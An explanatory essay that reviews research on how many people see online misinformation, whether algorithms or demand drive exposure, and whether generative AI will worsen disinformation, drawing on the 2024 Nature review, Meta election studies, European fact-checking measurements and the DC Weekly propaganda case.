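# "Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation" and the fear of an AI disinformation crisis

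## How many people see false content, according to the 2024 Nature review

The claim that artificial intelligence will cause a disinformation crisis is a forecast about public opinion, especially in elections. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, has made convincing false content easy to produce, and those who fear a crisis expect it to mislead voters on a large scale. For that to happen, people have to see the false content, and some of them have to believe it and act differently because of it, such as by changing their vote. AI most directly affects how false content is made. How many people see it is a separate question, which researchers were studying well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

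Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. Researchers mostly measure misinformation because they can check a statement against the facts more easily than they can establish its author's intent.

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed what those measurements had found in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*. Four of the five authors (Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan, Emily Thorson and Duncan Watts) work at American universities, and the fifth, David Rothschild, works at Microsoft Research. Their article is a Perspective, a Nature format for arguing a position from existing work, and it contains no new data. Most of the studies it covers are from the United States and Western Europe, largely between 2016 and 2021. In an Undark interview, *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*,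 Rothschild said the authors started from their own theories about where public debate had diverged from research, went through the literature, and then spent two and a half years in peer review. The article is therefore not a systematic review, which would have fixed its search rules in advance, and several of the studies it relies on most are the authors' own. The numbers come from separate datasets and mostly support the same conclusion, but the authors chose which ones to include.

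The review barely discusses AI. It mentions deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, only once, citing a count of 31 such videos on YouTube with more than 500,000 views each as an example of a number that sounds bigger than it is. Using the review to argue against fears about AI therefore requires an inference, one that Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had drawn from much the same evidence in 2023. The inference is roughly that if few people see false content today, and those few go looking for it, most of a larger supply may go unseen. This holds only if exposure is low and depends more on what people want than on what is available or what algorithms serve them.

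### Exposure, engagement and denominators

Budak and colleagues dispute three beliefs they say are common in public debate: that the average person sees a lot of false and extremist content, that platforms' algorithms are the main reason, and that social media is a primary cause of broader problems such as political polarization. Most of their figures concern the first belief.

Exposure means that content appeared in front of someone, whether or not they believed it or reacted to it. Engagement means visible reactions such as likes, shares and comments. Engagement data is far easier for outsiders to get, so journalists have often presented the posts with the most engagement as the most popular. But people share with an audience in mind and don't react publicly to most of what they read. In 2021, Allen, Mobius, Rothschild and Watts found that fake-news websites received 7.0% of clicks on links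 that Facebook users had publicly shared at least 100 times, but 2.5% in representative data, so relying on the widely shared links overstates fake news's share of clicks nearly threefold.

The review describes four errors that lead public debate to exaggerate exposure to false content. Commentators treat engagement with false content as a measure of exposure to it. They quote a large number of views without giving the total for the whole platform. They count the false items a person saw but leave out everything else that person saw. They also quote averages that a few heavy consumers have raised.

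Views of false content are a small share of the total on Facebook, which is very large. In the first quarter of 2023, Facebook's 20 most widely viewed posts in the United States had a combined 776.3 million views, which the company reported as 0.04% of all content views there that quarter. That implies a total of about 1.9 trillion views in three months. By comparison, The New York Times reported in November 2020 that a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden had drawn more than 17 million views across social media. That number is about 0.0009% of 1.9 trillion, or roughly one view in 110,000.

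This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because only hundreds of thousands of the video's views were on Facebook, while the 1.9 trillion figure covers Facebook alone and comes from more than two years later. Even so, if all 17 million views had fallen on one average day of that quarter, they would have made up less than 0.1 percent of the day's total.

The review's main figures for exposure look like this:

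| Content counted | Denominator | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from 490 untrustworthy websites | Americans' visits to news sites | 5.9% | Around the 2016 election |
| Links to untrustworthy sources | Political links seen on Twitter | 6.7% | 2016 campaign |
| Untrustworthy websites | Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany | 0.1–4.4% | 2017–2021 |
| Far-left and far-right sources | YouTube watch time | Under 0.5% | 2016–2019 |
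| Fake-news websites | Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% | Study of 2020 |
| Posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency | Content Americans saw in the Facebook news feed | 0.004% | Before the 2016 election |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different lists of suspect sites and calculated shares of different totals. The 5.9% and the 0.1% both describe Americans, but the first is a share of visits to news sites and the second is a share of the whole media diet, much of which is television, where Americans get most of their news. Both figures can be quoted truthfully, so a writer can make the problem look large or small by choosing between them. The 5.9% is more useful for judging how much of the news that people read online is suspect. Americans' own estimate is far higher. In a Gallup survey, they put the share of misinformation in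 the news they see on social media at 65%.

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts, reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election. That figure includes everyone who came across even one of its posts. Its posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in the news feed, or one item in 25,000. Newspapers and books widely repeated the 126 million figure, while the 0.004% figure got much less attention.

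### The heaviest consumers

Exposure to false content is concentrated among a small share of people, which an average doesn't show. Grinberg and colleagues found that during and just after the 2016 campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites.

If 1,000 users have 1,000 exposures to false content in total, and ten of them account for 800, those ten have 80 each. The other 990 share the remaining 200, or about 0.2 each. A user in the top 1% therefore has roughly 400 times the exposure of an average user in the other 99%. The overall average of one exposure per person represents neither group well, since it is about five times the average for the 990 and one-eightieth of the figure for the ten.

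Exposure is also concentrated in other datasets in the review, to varying degrees. On YouTube, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that 6.3% of users had 79.8% of the exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020, which means their average exposure was about 59 times that of other users. Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied had 70% of the exposures to the Russian accounts' tweets, and 10% had 98%. Less than 1% of Americans accounted for 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content that people read online between 2016 and 2019.

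Those studies mostly had to rely on browsing records or samples of users. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) used Meta's own records for all active American adults on its two platforms. Nyhan and Thorson co-wrote this study too. It counted content from pages, groups, accounts and websites that Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly found to be publishing falsehoods. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, discusses the results in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what appeared in the median Facebook user's feed and 0.1% in the median Instagram user's.

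That supports the finding of low exposure. But exposure was much less concentrated on Facebook than on Twitter. Nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content went to 23% of Facebook accounts, or some 53 million. The average account in that group received about 13 times as much as the average account outside it, compared with 400 times on Twitter. Budak and colleagues conclude that exposure is "highly concentrated among small groups of extremists", but 53 million accounts are hard to describe that way. The description better fits the most exposed 2.5% of users, for whom untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

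### Algorithms or demand

Budak and colleagues argue that people see little false content more because they want little of it than because platforms' ranking systems hold it back. They also argue that algorithms on average push people towards more moderate material. The reason for low exposure matters for any forecast, since a company can change its ranking overnight.

The review's main evidence is an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, randomly assigned consenting users to either the usual algorithmic feed or one that showed the newest posts first. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed, while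 the share from politically like-minded sources was somewhat lower, at 48.1% against 53.7%. The increase in untrustworthy content is the opposite of what we would expect if the algorithm had been feeding people falsehoods. After three months, the two groups did not differ measurably in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues trained bots on the YouTube viewing histories of real people and let them follow the site's recommendations. The bots ended up watching less partisan content than the people had. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues found that only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. Viewers of those videos tended to arrive through subscriptions or links on other sites, and they were more likely than others to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand. The far-right social network Parler went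 offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Ribeiro and colleagues found no discernible drop in its users' overall consumption of fringe content, because the users moved to similar sites.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the Facebook experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointing out that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so for much of that time the "usual" algorithm was an emergency version. In a separate Meta dataset, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the changes could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had reported an untrustworthy share 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological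 one, which is the same gap as "more than two-thirds higher" in the chronological feed.

If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less of it than the chronological feed. That difference is in the same direction as the original result but only a little over half the size. The estimate is rough, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began before the emergency changes did. Bagchi and colleagues also draw a lesson that is hard to reconcile with an emphasis on demand. If Meta could cut the untrustworthy share by about a quarter simply by adjusting its ranking, then algorithms have considerable power over exposure, and the low figures depend partly on how companies choose to use that power.

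Experiments that switch an algorithm off also may not remove all of its influence. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, a 2025 discussion of such trials, notes that a chronological feed still carries posts that other people found through algorithms and reshared. An algorithm may also have suggested the accounts a person follows.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change their political views, just as on Facebook. People who switched the other way shifted in a conservative direction on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined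 index, and began to follow more conservative activists. Leaving the algorithmic feed may have made so little difference because users kept the accounts they already followed.

Gauthier and colleagues' result weakens an argument that the Nature review relies on. Budak and colleagues treat the accounts that people follow as evidence of their preferences, but X's algorithm partly shaped those choices. Gauthier and colleagues measured political slant, so their result does not show that the algorithm spreads falsehoods. They also cannot rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ in some hidden way from people who had not.

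The closest thing to a test of how Twitter's algorithm affects exposure to false content is small. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), Duskin, Schafer and colleagues ran automated accounts during the 2022 midterm elections and compared both feeds for 18 of them. The algorithm raised the proportion of tweets about false or misleading election stories for right-leaning and neutral accounts. It lowered the number of links to low-quality sources overall, though such links took up a larger relative share for left-leaning and neutral accounts. Whom an account followed often mattered more than the algorithm, so demand in this sense looks like the stronger force here too, although the algorithm did not pull every account towards the centre.

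### From seeing to believing

Low exposure limits the direct harm false content can do to most people, but the content may still change the minds of those who see it. Budak and colleagues argue that people too readily infer causes from trends that rose together. Polarization and social media use have both grown for decades, but when researchers had Americans stay off Facebook, their dislike of the opposing party did not measurably fall, although their disagreement on issues did. A similar trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina left people with less favourable views of other ethnic groups. Eady and colleagues found no association between exposure to the Russian tweets of 2016 and changes in attitudes or voting. The French yellow-vest protesters organised on Facebook, but the French had been holding street protests for two centuries without it. Budak and colleagues accept that social media probably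 causes some problems, but they deny that anyone has shown it to be a primary cause of these.

In the most direct test, which came later, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by repeat sources of misinformation for half of nearly 16,000 volunteers, for three months around the 2020 election. Exposure to those sources in the volunteers' feeds fell by about 70%. This had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, the ability to tell true from false, polarization or trust in the media. The result held even for people who had previously seen the most posts from those sources, although the estimates for them are less precise.

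How much that proves depends on how much the treatment changed what people saw. UTS reports that it removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user in the study saw each day, at a time when Meta's emergency measures were already cleaning up everyone's feed. The result is good evidence that removing a few posts for a few months will not undo a belief, but weaker evidence that years of such posts did nothing to form it.

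Larger changes to the feed have had some effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, including Budak, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Its five alternative rankings promoted content such as constructive posts, posts that appealed to both parties and reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That is small, but the gap has been widening by only about 0.6 degrees a year. The rankings had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news.

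### Gaps in the evidence

Budak and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. Most researchers could not see what appeared inside the platforms, least of all in mobile browsers and apps, where much social media use happens. Most also relied on source-level measures, which count everything from a site rated untrustworthy as suspect without checking each item. These measures overstate exposure because such sites also publish plenty that is true, but they understate it when fact-checkers miss a site or a respectable outlet publishes something false. Budak and colleagues judge that the overall picture holds despite both errors, while critics of the low-exposure findings think the understatement is much larger than the overstatement.

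The most serious gap may be geographical. "Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation" argues that false and extremist content probably takes up more of people's information diets outside the United States and Western Europe, where reliable news outlets may be fewer and platforms spend less on moderation. In 2020, only 13% of the 3.2 million hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States. By 2021, the company offered its services in 110 languages, but had people reviewing content in only 70 of them and had published its rules in only 50. We therefore can't assume that a figure such as 5.9% of news visits applies to India or Nigeria.

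The review's finding also can't be assumed to hold for later years. Rothschild told Undark that the short videos of TikTok and its imitators are a very different experience from the news feeds of a few years earlier. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, and the 2026 study's researchers warned, according to UTS, that exposure to falsehoods there "could increase considerably".

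The typical user sees little false content, so Budak and colleagues want researchers and platforms to measure exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they think the danger of violence and other real-world harm is greatest. They want platforms to answer for the tools, including subscriptions and group invitations, that let suppliers of false and extremist content build an audience and earn money from it. They also call attention to politicians and the mainstream press, who can spread a false claim to far more people than saw it online.

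## What exposure figures leave out

Most of the exposure counts in the Nature review cover only sites rated untrustworthy, so they miss misleading claims from politicians and respected newspapers. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue that misinformation is too common to neglect under "reasonably inclusive" definitions, and that it changes important beliefs and behaviour. Ullrich Ecker, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and the same six co-authors also made their case in Nature that year, in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*.

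### What counts as misinformation

In *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2024) accept that fabricated news is a small part of what the average person in the West reads and watches. They think researchers should also count subtler kinds of misinformation, such as "paltering", which means misleading people with true information by presenting it selectively or out of context. Grinberg and colleagues, whose Twitter study supplied some of the Nature review's main figures, counted only websites known for fabricated stories. Counting items also misses people who never see the original falsehood but are reached by it indirectly. Several dubious sources can contribute to a story that news organisations then spread to a wider public, even though they would never cite those sources.

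Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated how much the definition of misinformation matters. They ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine content changed intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the results to 13,206 vaccine-related links, then weighted each link's effect by its Facebook views. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

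The flagged links did more harm per view. For the unflagged content to do so much more harm in total, people must have seen it more than 46 times as often. One unflagged example was a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died after vaccination. An exploratory estimate suggested that without the sceptical content, as many as 3 million more Americans might have had the vaccine. These figures are projections from experiments on what people intended to do, so they are less certain than a count of actual vaccinations.

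Duncan Watts co-wrote both this study and the Nature review, and they appeared within a week of each other. The study is compatible with the review, since flagged falsehoods had very little effect. It also fits what Ecker and colleagues would expect, because a researcher who counted only those falsehoods would have missed nearly all of the estimated harm.

It is less clear that the Tribune article was misinformation. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes an article of this kind as factual, while MIT Sloan (2024) calls such content misleading. It can be both, since the death was real but readers who aren't told how rare such deaths are may overestimate the risk. But if accurate stories can count as misinformation, fact-checkers have to judge the impression a story leaves as well as its claims, and they will agree less often. The wider definition also weakens the link to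 AI. Generative AI makes fabrication easier, but most of the harm in this study came from content that fact-checkers had not flagged as false, including accurate news.

### A quarter of TikTok posts

SIMODS, a European project led by the non-profit fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, has fact-checkers judge each post instead of using source lists. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025.

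The researchers searched for about 100 keywords per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, such as "migrants". The others were ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". The searches produced about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views, and the researchers used a language model to help remove off-topic posts. They then drew about 500 posts per platform and country at random, with each post's chance proportional to its views. A video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be drawn as one with 10,000. The share of false posts in the sample is therefore an estimate of the share of views that went to false posts.

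Fact-checkers labelled a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a false or misleading claim that might cause public harm. The researchers then calculated its share as follows:

false posts ÷ (false posts + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

Unverifiable posts are mostly opinion. The table gives the results alongside those of an earlier round in March and April 2025, from Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*. The last column shows how many of the false posts in October contained AI-generated images or video.

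| Platform | False posts, spring 2025 | False posts, October 2025 | 95% interval, October | AI share of false posts, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% | 22.6–27.5% | 24% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% | 13.2–16.8% | 7% |
| YouTube | 8% | 12% | 10.6–13.9% | 19% |
| X | 11% | 11% | 9.0–12.2% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% | 6.5–9.2% | 2.6% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% | 0.5–1.5% | None found |

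The formula leaves out "borderline" posts, which support a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood. These are close to what Ecker and colleagues want to include. Counting them as misleading raises TikTok's share from 25% to 40.5%, Facebook's from 15% to 29% and YouTube's from 12% to 26%.

The choice of keywords probably pushes all these figures up. Fact-checkers dropped any ambiguous or misinformation-related keyword if they found no viral falsehood in its first 20 results. Weighting by views cannot correct for this, because it applies only to posts that the searches found. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, tested how much the keywords mattered by repeatedly redrawing the list at random. For TikTok in the spring round, the interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%.

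Better access to data may account for some of the apparent rise between the two rounds. Only TikTok and YouTube showed a significant increase, and they were the two platforms that gave the researchers new access between the rounds. The averages also hide large differences between countries. On TikTok, the false share was about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

These figures are far higher than those in the Nature review, mostly because they are percentages of a smaller total. As an invented example, suppose a person watches 1,000 TikTok videos in a week, 40 of them are about the five topics, and ten of those 40 are false. The ten false videos are 25% of the videos on those topics, but only 1% of what the person saw on TikTok. If TikTok takes up a tenth of the person's media use, they are about 0.1% of the total.

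Misinformation's share of the whole media diet is useful for judging how much of people's attention falsehoods take up, but the SIMODS figures are more useful for judging what people find when they learn about a subject on TikTok. Budak and colleagues cite evidence that competing messages weaken persuasion, and they infer that misinformation is likely to have a small effect when it is a tiny share of the information someone sees. But a false claim about vaccines competes with accurate information about vaccines, not with football clips, and the SIMODS figures come closer to measuring that balance.

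SIMODS cannot test the review's claim that exposure is concentrated, because it samples posts and does not follow people. A thousand views may come from a thousand people who each watched once or from a hundred who each watched ten times. Similarly, a false share of 25% could mean that every user sees some falsehoods about these topics, or that a minority sees almost nothing else.

Engagement can differ substantially from exposure. On X, accounts that had repeatedly posted falsehoods received about ten times as many interactions per post and follower as credible accounts, and about five times as many views. Using interactions to estimate audience size would therefore overstate their advantage roughly twofold.

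### How much of it AI made

The AI figures are shares of false content, so they have to be multiplied by the share of content that is false. On TikTok, 24% of 25% is 6%, so about one in 17 views of posts on the five topics went to a false post with AI imagery. On YouTube, the equivalent share is about 2%. AI-made false posts in the whole sample had about 34 million views, less than 2% of the sample's 1.9 billion.

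Fact-checkers identified AI images and video by eye and did not try to detect AI-written text, so the true share may be higher. Science Feedback interprets these numbers as a sign of rapid growth, but the spring round did not measure AI content. We therefore don't know whether AI added to the false content people saw or replaced falsehoods made in other ways.

Most of this content was about health rather than politics, with health accounting for 57% of the AI-made false posts on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. These posts are a reason to worry about health advice, but they provide little evidence about elections. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro" in a white coat claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views, and the channel, which posted only videos of this invented doctor, was earning advertising money.

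Only 16.5% of the AI-made false posts carried a visible label. The report also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero for the other platforms. It presents these as each platform's own labelling rate, but then the overall rate could not be higher than 14%. The three figures add up to about 16.5%, so they are probably shares of all AI-made false posts across the platforms. For example, they would fit 18 labelled posts out of 109, with 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. If the figures are shares of the total, TikTok labelled more than 14% of its own AI-made false posts.

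### Symptom or cause

Even a perfect count of exposure would not measure how much harm the content does. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree with Ecker and colleagues that misinformation should not be ignored, and they accept that it shapes the form of people's mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that this shows it causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, deeper problems such as distrust and polarization lead people both to accept false claims and to behave in ways that others blame on those claims. In *Misinformation is the symptom not the disease*, the philosopher Daniel Williams likewise says that misinformation is often a sign of deeper problems. If they are right, a flood of AI-made falsehoods might change the reasons distrustful people give for their behaviour more than the behaviour itself.

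Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that social problems make people more likely to believe false claims, and that false claims can in turn make those problems worse. In *Thinking clearly about misinformation*, Tay and colleagues had already imagined a world identical to ours except that it contains no misinformation. If misinformation were only a symptom, nothing else in that world would be different, which they find implausible. They compare the situation to a fire, which needs both oxygen and a lit match. Similarly, a false claim can be a cause even though distrust also has to be present.

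The thought experiment only partly answers Altay and Mercier, who accept that people's beliefs would be different. They dispute the effect on behaviour, where the evidence is thinner. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, finds that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs and considerably smaller ones on attitudes. *The gateway (mis)belief model* does cite experiments in which climate misinformation made people less willing to sign a petition or reduce their carbon footprint, though these are modest commitments compared with refusing a vaccine.

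Better evidence on behaviour comes from American cable television. A news channel's position in the line-up varies roughly at random from place to place and affects how much people watch it. Simonov and colleagues, cited by Tay and colleagues, used this variation to show that watching Fox News reduced social distancing early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Viewers' earlier distrust does not determine the channel's position, so distrust alone cannot explain the result. But the study measured the effect of a whole channel, including its opinions and choice of stories, so it cannot isolate the effect of false claims. Altay and Mercier's view gets some support from the 2020 Facebook experiment in which removing repeat sources of misinformation had no measurable effect, although that experiment removed only a few posts a day.

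To separate the two views, researchers would have to change people's exposure to false claims without changing their underlying trust, then record their behaviour over months or years. Their behaviour should change only if misinformation is a cause as well as a symptom, in which case those who saw more falsehoods might also become more distrustful. Raising trust and watching vaccine refusal fall would not settle the matter, because both sides expect that. A tiny effect would be enough to make misinformation "both a symptom and a cause", but not to justify fears of a crisis.

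### Harm without mass persuasion

A few people are enough to cause violence, so low average exposure to false content does not rule it out. If such content pushed one person in 100,000 towards violence, an experiment with 16,000 volunteers would almost certainly miss the effect. Yet among the 53 million Facebook accounts that received most of the untrustworthy content in 2020, it would amount to about 530 people. Budak and colleagues accept the general point and refer to "worrying evidence" that links social media to hate crimes and civil unrest. The concentrated exposure they found makes mass persuasion less likely, but it does little to reduce the risk of violence.

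Both sides also agree that politicians and the mainstream media spread false claims. Ecker and colleagues see this as a reason to take misinformation more seriously, while Budak and colleagues see it as a reason to pay less attention to social media algorithms and more to politicians and journalists. An AI fake that few people see online could still reach millions if a politician repeats it or television news reports on it.

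False content can also do harm when nobody believes it. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that those who spread disinformation increasingly aim to leave people unsure what is true and whom to trust, as well as to persuade them of particular claims. They say generative AI speeds up the production and personalisation of misleading content but also provides tools to detect it. Tay and colleagues suggest that trust can also suffer when people see through a false claim. A Republican who recognises a Democrat's claim as nonsense may think less of Democrats afterwards, and the same can happen in reverse. A study that tested only whether people believed the claim would miss this harm.

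Budak and colleagues acknowledge that even a small amount of misinformation might reduce public trust, especially when people exaggerate how much of it there is. They add that if exaggeration is part of the problem, correcting it becomes more important. But because their review is mainly about how exposure affects mass opinion, they do not examine the evidence on trust in depth, and their low exposure figures do not show that trust is unharmed. Tay and colleagues cite research suggesting that people become less satisfied with democracy when they think election misinformation has influenced others. Some of the damage to trust may therefore come from public alarm about misinformation, and a study that measured only how much false content people saw could not distinguish that damage from the damage done by the content itself.

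## What generative AI changes

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argued within a year of ChatGPT's release that generative AI would leave the main limits on misinformation in place. They responded to three fears: that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to individuals. They mostly set aside a fourth, that chatbots would misinform people by accident, because they saw no clear way for such mistakes to pose a significant risk to society.

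### Quantity

Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that AI makes misinformation easier to produce. They argue that people would consume more of it only if they already wanted more than they could find, and they see no sign of that. Misinformation is plentiful, cheap to make and rarely behind a paywall, yet the average internet user consumes very little. The people who consume a lot have no special access to it, but they trust institutions less and are more partisan than others. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online worldwide but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand depends on conditions outside the internet. AI also does not increase the limited attention people have.

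This reasoning treats demand as the main limit on the spread of misinformation, but Meta's emergency ranking changes in 2020 suggest that distribution matters too. Someone who can cheaply test thousands of AI-written posts might find some that ranking systems promote.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines how one propaganda outlet used AI. DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word, mainly from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site. On 20 September, it began publishing articles that an OpenAI model had rewritten. The operators revealed their use of AI by leaving some of the model's notes in the published text, including one about favouring Republicans and portraying Democrats negatively.

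Wack and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles that the site posted between April and November 2023. After the switch, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. It also covered a wider range of topics, because the operators could now take a story from a mainstream outlet and have the model add the slant. Other things may have changed too, but the leaked notes leave little doubt that AI was responsible for much of the change.

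The researchers did not measure readership, so their study cannot show whether people consumed more misinformation as a result. But most of the articles probably served to make DC Weekly look like a working newsroom, which is a use for extra supply that the demand argument leaves out. The operators used the site to spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, and so did members of the US Congress. The other articles could serve their purpose with hardly any readers, although we don't know whether the yacht story would have spread just as far without them.

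### Quality

Better fakes might mislead more people, but Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that misinformers have long had Photoshop and often don't bother with it. A cheapfake, such as a cropped photograph or an old video with a new caption, is enough if it supports a story people already want to believe. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that the source of a video matters more than its realism. A poor smartphone video shared by the BBC has far more impact than a sharp one shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

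Wack and colleagues' survey supports this scepticism. They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten that DC Weekly published before it switched to AI and ten from afterwards. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The AI articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. An early model produced the AI articles, and experienced partisan writers wrote most of the earlier ones. AI let the site's operators more than double their output without making it noticeably less persuasive, which is useful to a propagandist even if individual articles are no more persuasive than before.

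Simon, Altay and Mercier also expected AI to improve reliable journalism. Two years later, Simon and Altay assumed that misinformers would benefit more. Newsrooms adopt AI cautiously because mistakes damage their reputation, while people who spread fabrications have little to lose if caught.

### The 20-to-100 calculation

The 2023 paper contains one striking number. According to its authors, AI would tip the scales towards misinformation only if it boosted the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as it boosted that of reliable content. They take this from a 2022 paper that Altay and Mercier wrote with Alberto Acerbi. The range matches what we get if misinformation makes up between 1% and 5% of the news people consume:

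reliable share ÷ false share = 95 ÷ 5 = 19, or 99 ÷ 1 = 99

Suppose people read 100 news items, of which five are false. If AI makes reliable news 1% more appealing, and people read 1% more of it, they read 0.95 more reliable items. Misinformation would have to become 19% more appealing for them to read 0.95 more false ones. If only one item in 100 is false, misinformation would have to become 99% more appealing to match the increase in reliable news.

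The calculation assumes that AI makes reliable news more appealing and that consumption rises in proportion to appeal. If AI doesn't make reliable news more appealing, any gain for misinformation shifts the balance in its favor, and Simon and Altay's later concession gives reason to think this could happen. The calculation also assumes that one more reliable article does as much good as one more false article does harm, even when the two are about different subjects.

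The ratio also depends heavily on which content is counted. In Science Feedback's sample of TikTok posts on five contested topics, 25% were false, so the other posts outnumbered them only three to one. In 2020, untrustworthy sources already supplied most of the political and social content that the most exposed Facebook users saw from pages and groups.

Harm could begin long before misinformation outweighs reliable news. If people read twice as many false items and the same number of reliable ones, the false share would rise from 5% to about 9.5%. Reliable news would still outweigh misinformation by more than nine to one, but any harm that depends on the number of false items people see might double. The calculation is a good reply to the fear that falsehoods will drown out accurate news, but it doesn't rule out the much weaker claim that AI will do damage.

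### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes may also help people with something to hide dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that it doesn't depend on AI, since Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017. In their view, a denial works mainly when the audience already trusts the person or shares their politics. Simon and Altay accept that there is limited evidence that the tactic helps politicians, but they know of no systematic research showing that claiming "it's just AI" has reshaped a major political story.

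In 2024, a claim went viral that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were fake because her plane did not reflect the crowd. The Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, explained that the plane was angled away, and that thousands of people had seen the crowd and journalists had taken their own pictures. That made the claim easy to disprove. A secret recording of two people in a room has no such witnesses. Someone who denied such a recording used to have to explain how anybody could have faked it, but can now say it was made with AI.

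AI may also weaken trust more generally. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who saw deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after researchers told them the content was fake. Simon and Altay suspect that people will respond by relying more on sources they already trust, which would protect established news outlets better than unfamiliar ones.

### Personalization

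Microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. Campaigns could never afford to write a separate message for every voter, and AI removes that cost. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that getting a message in front of people costs more than writing it, and that generative AI does not reduce this larger cost. Simon and Altay add that voter data is often patchy or out of date, and that most Democratic campaign teams in the US used AI in 2024 for routine jobs such as drafting emails. They also cite an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

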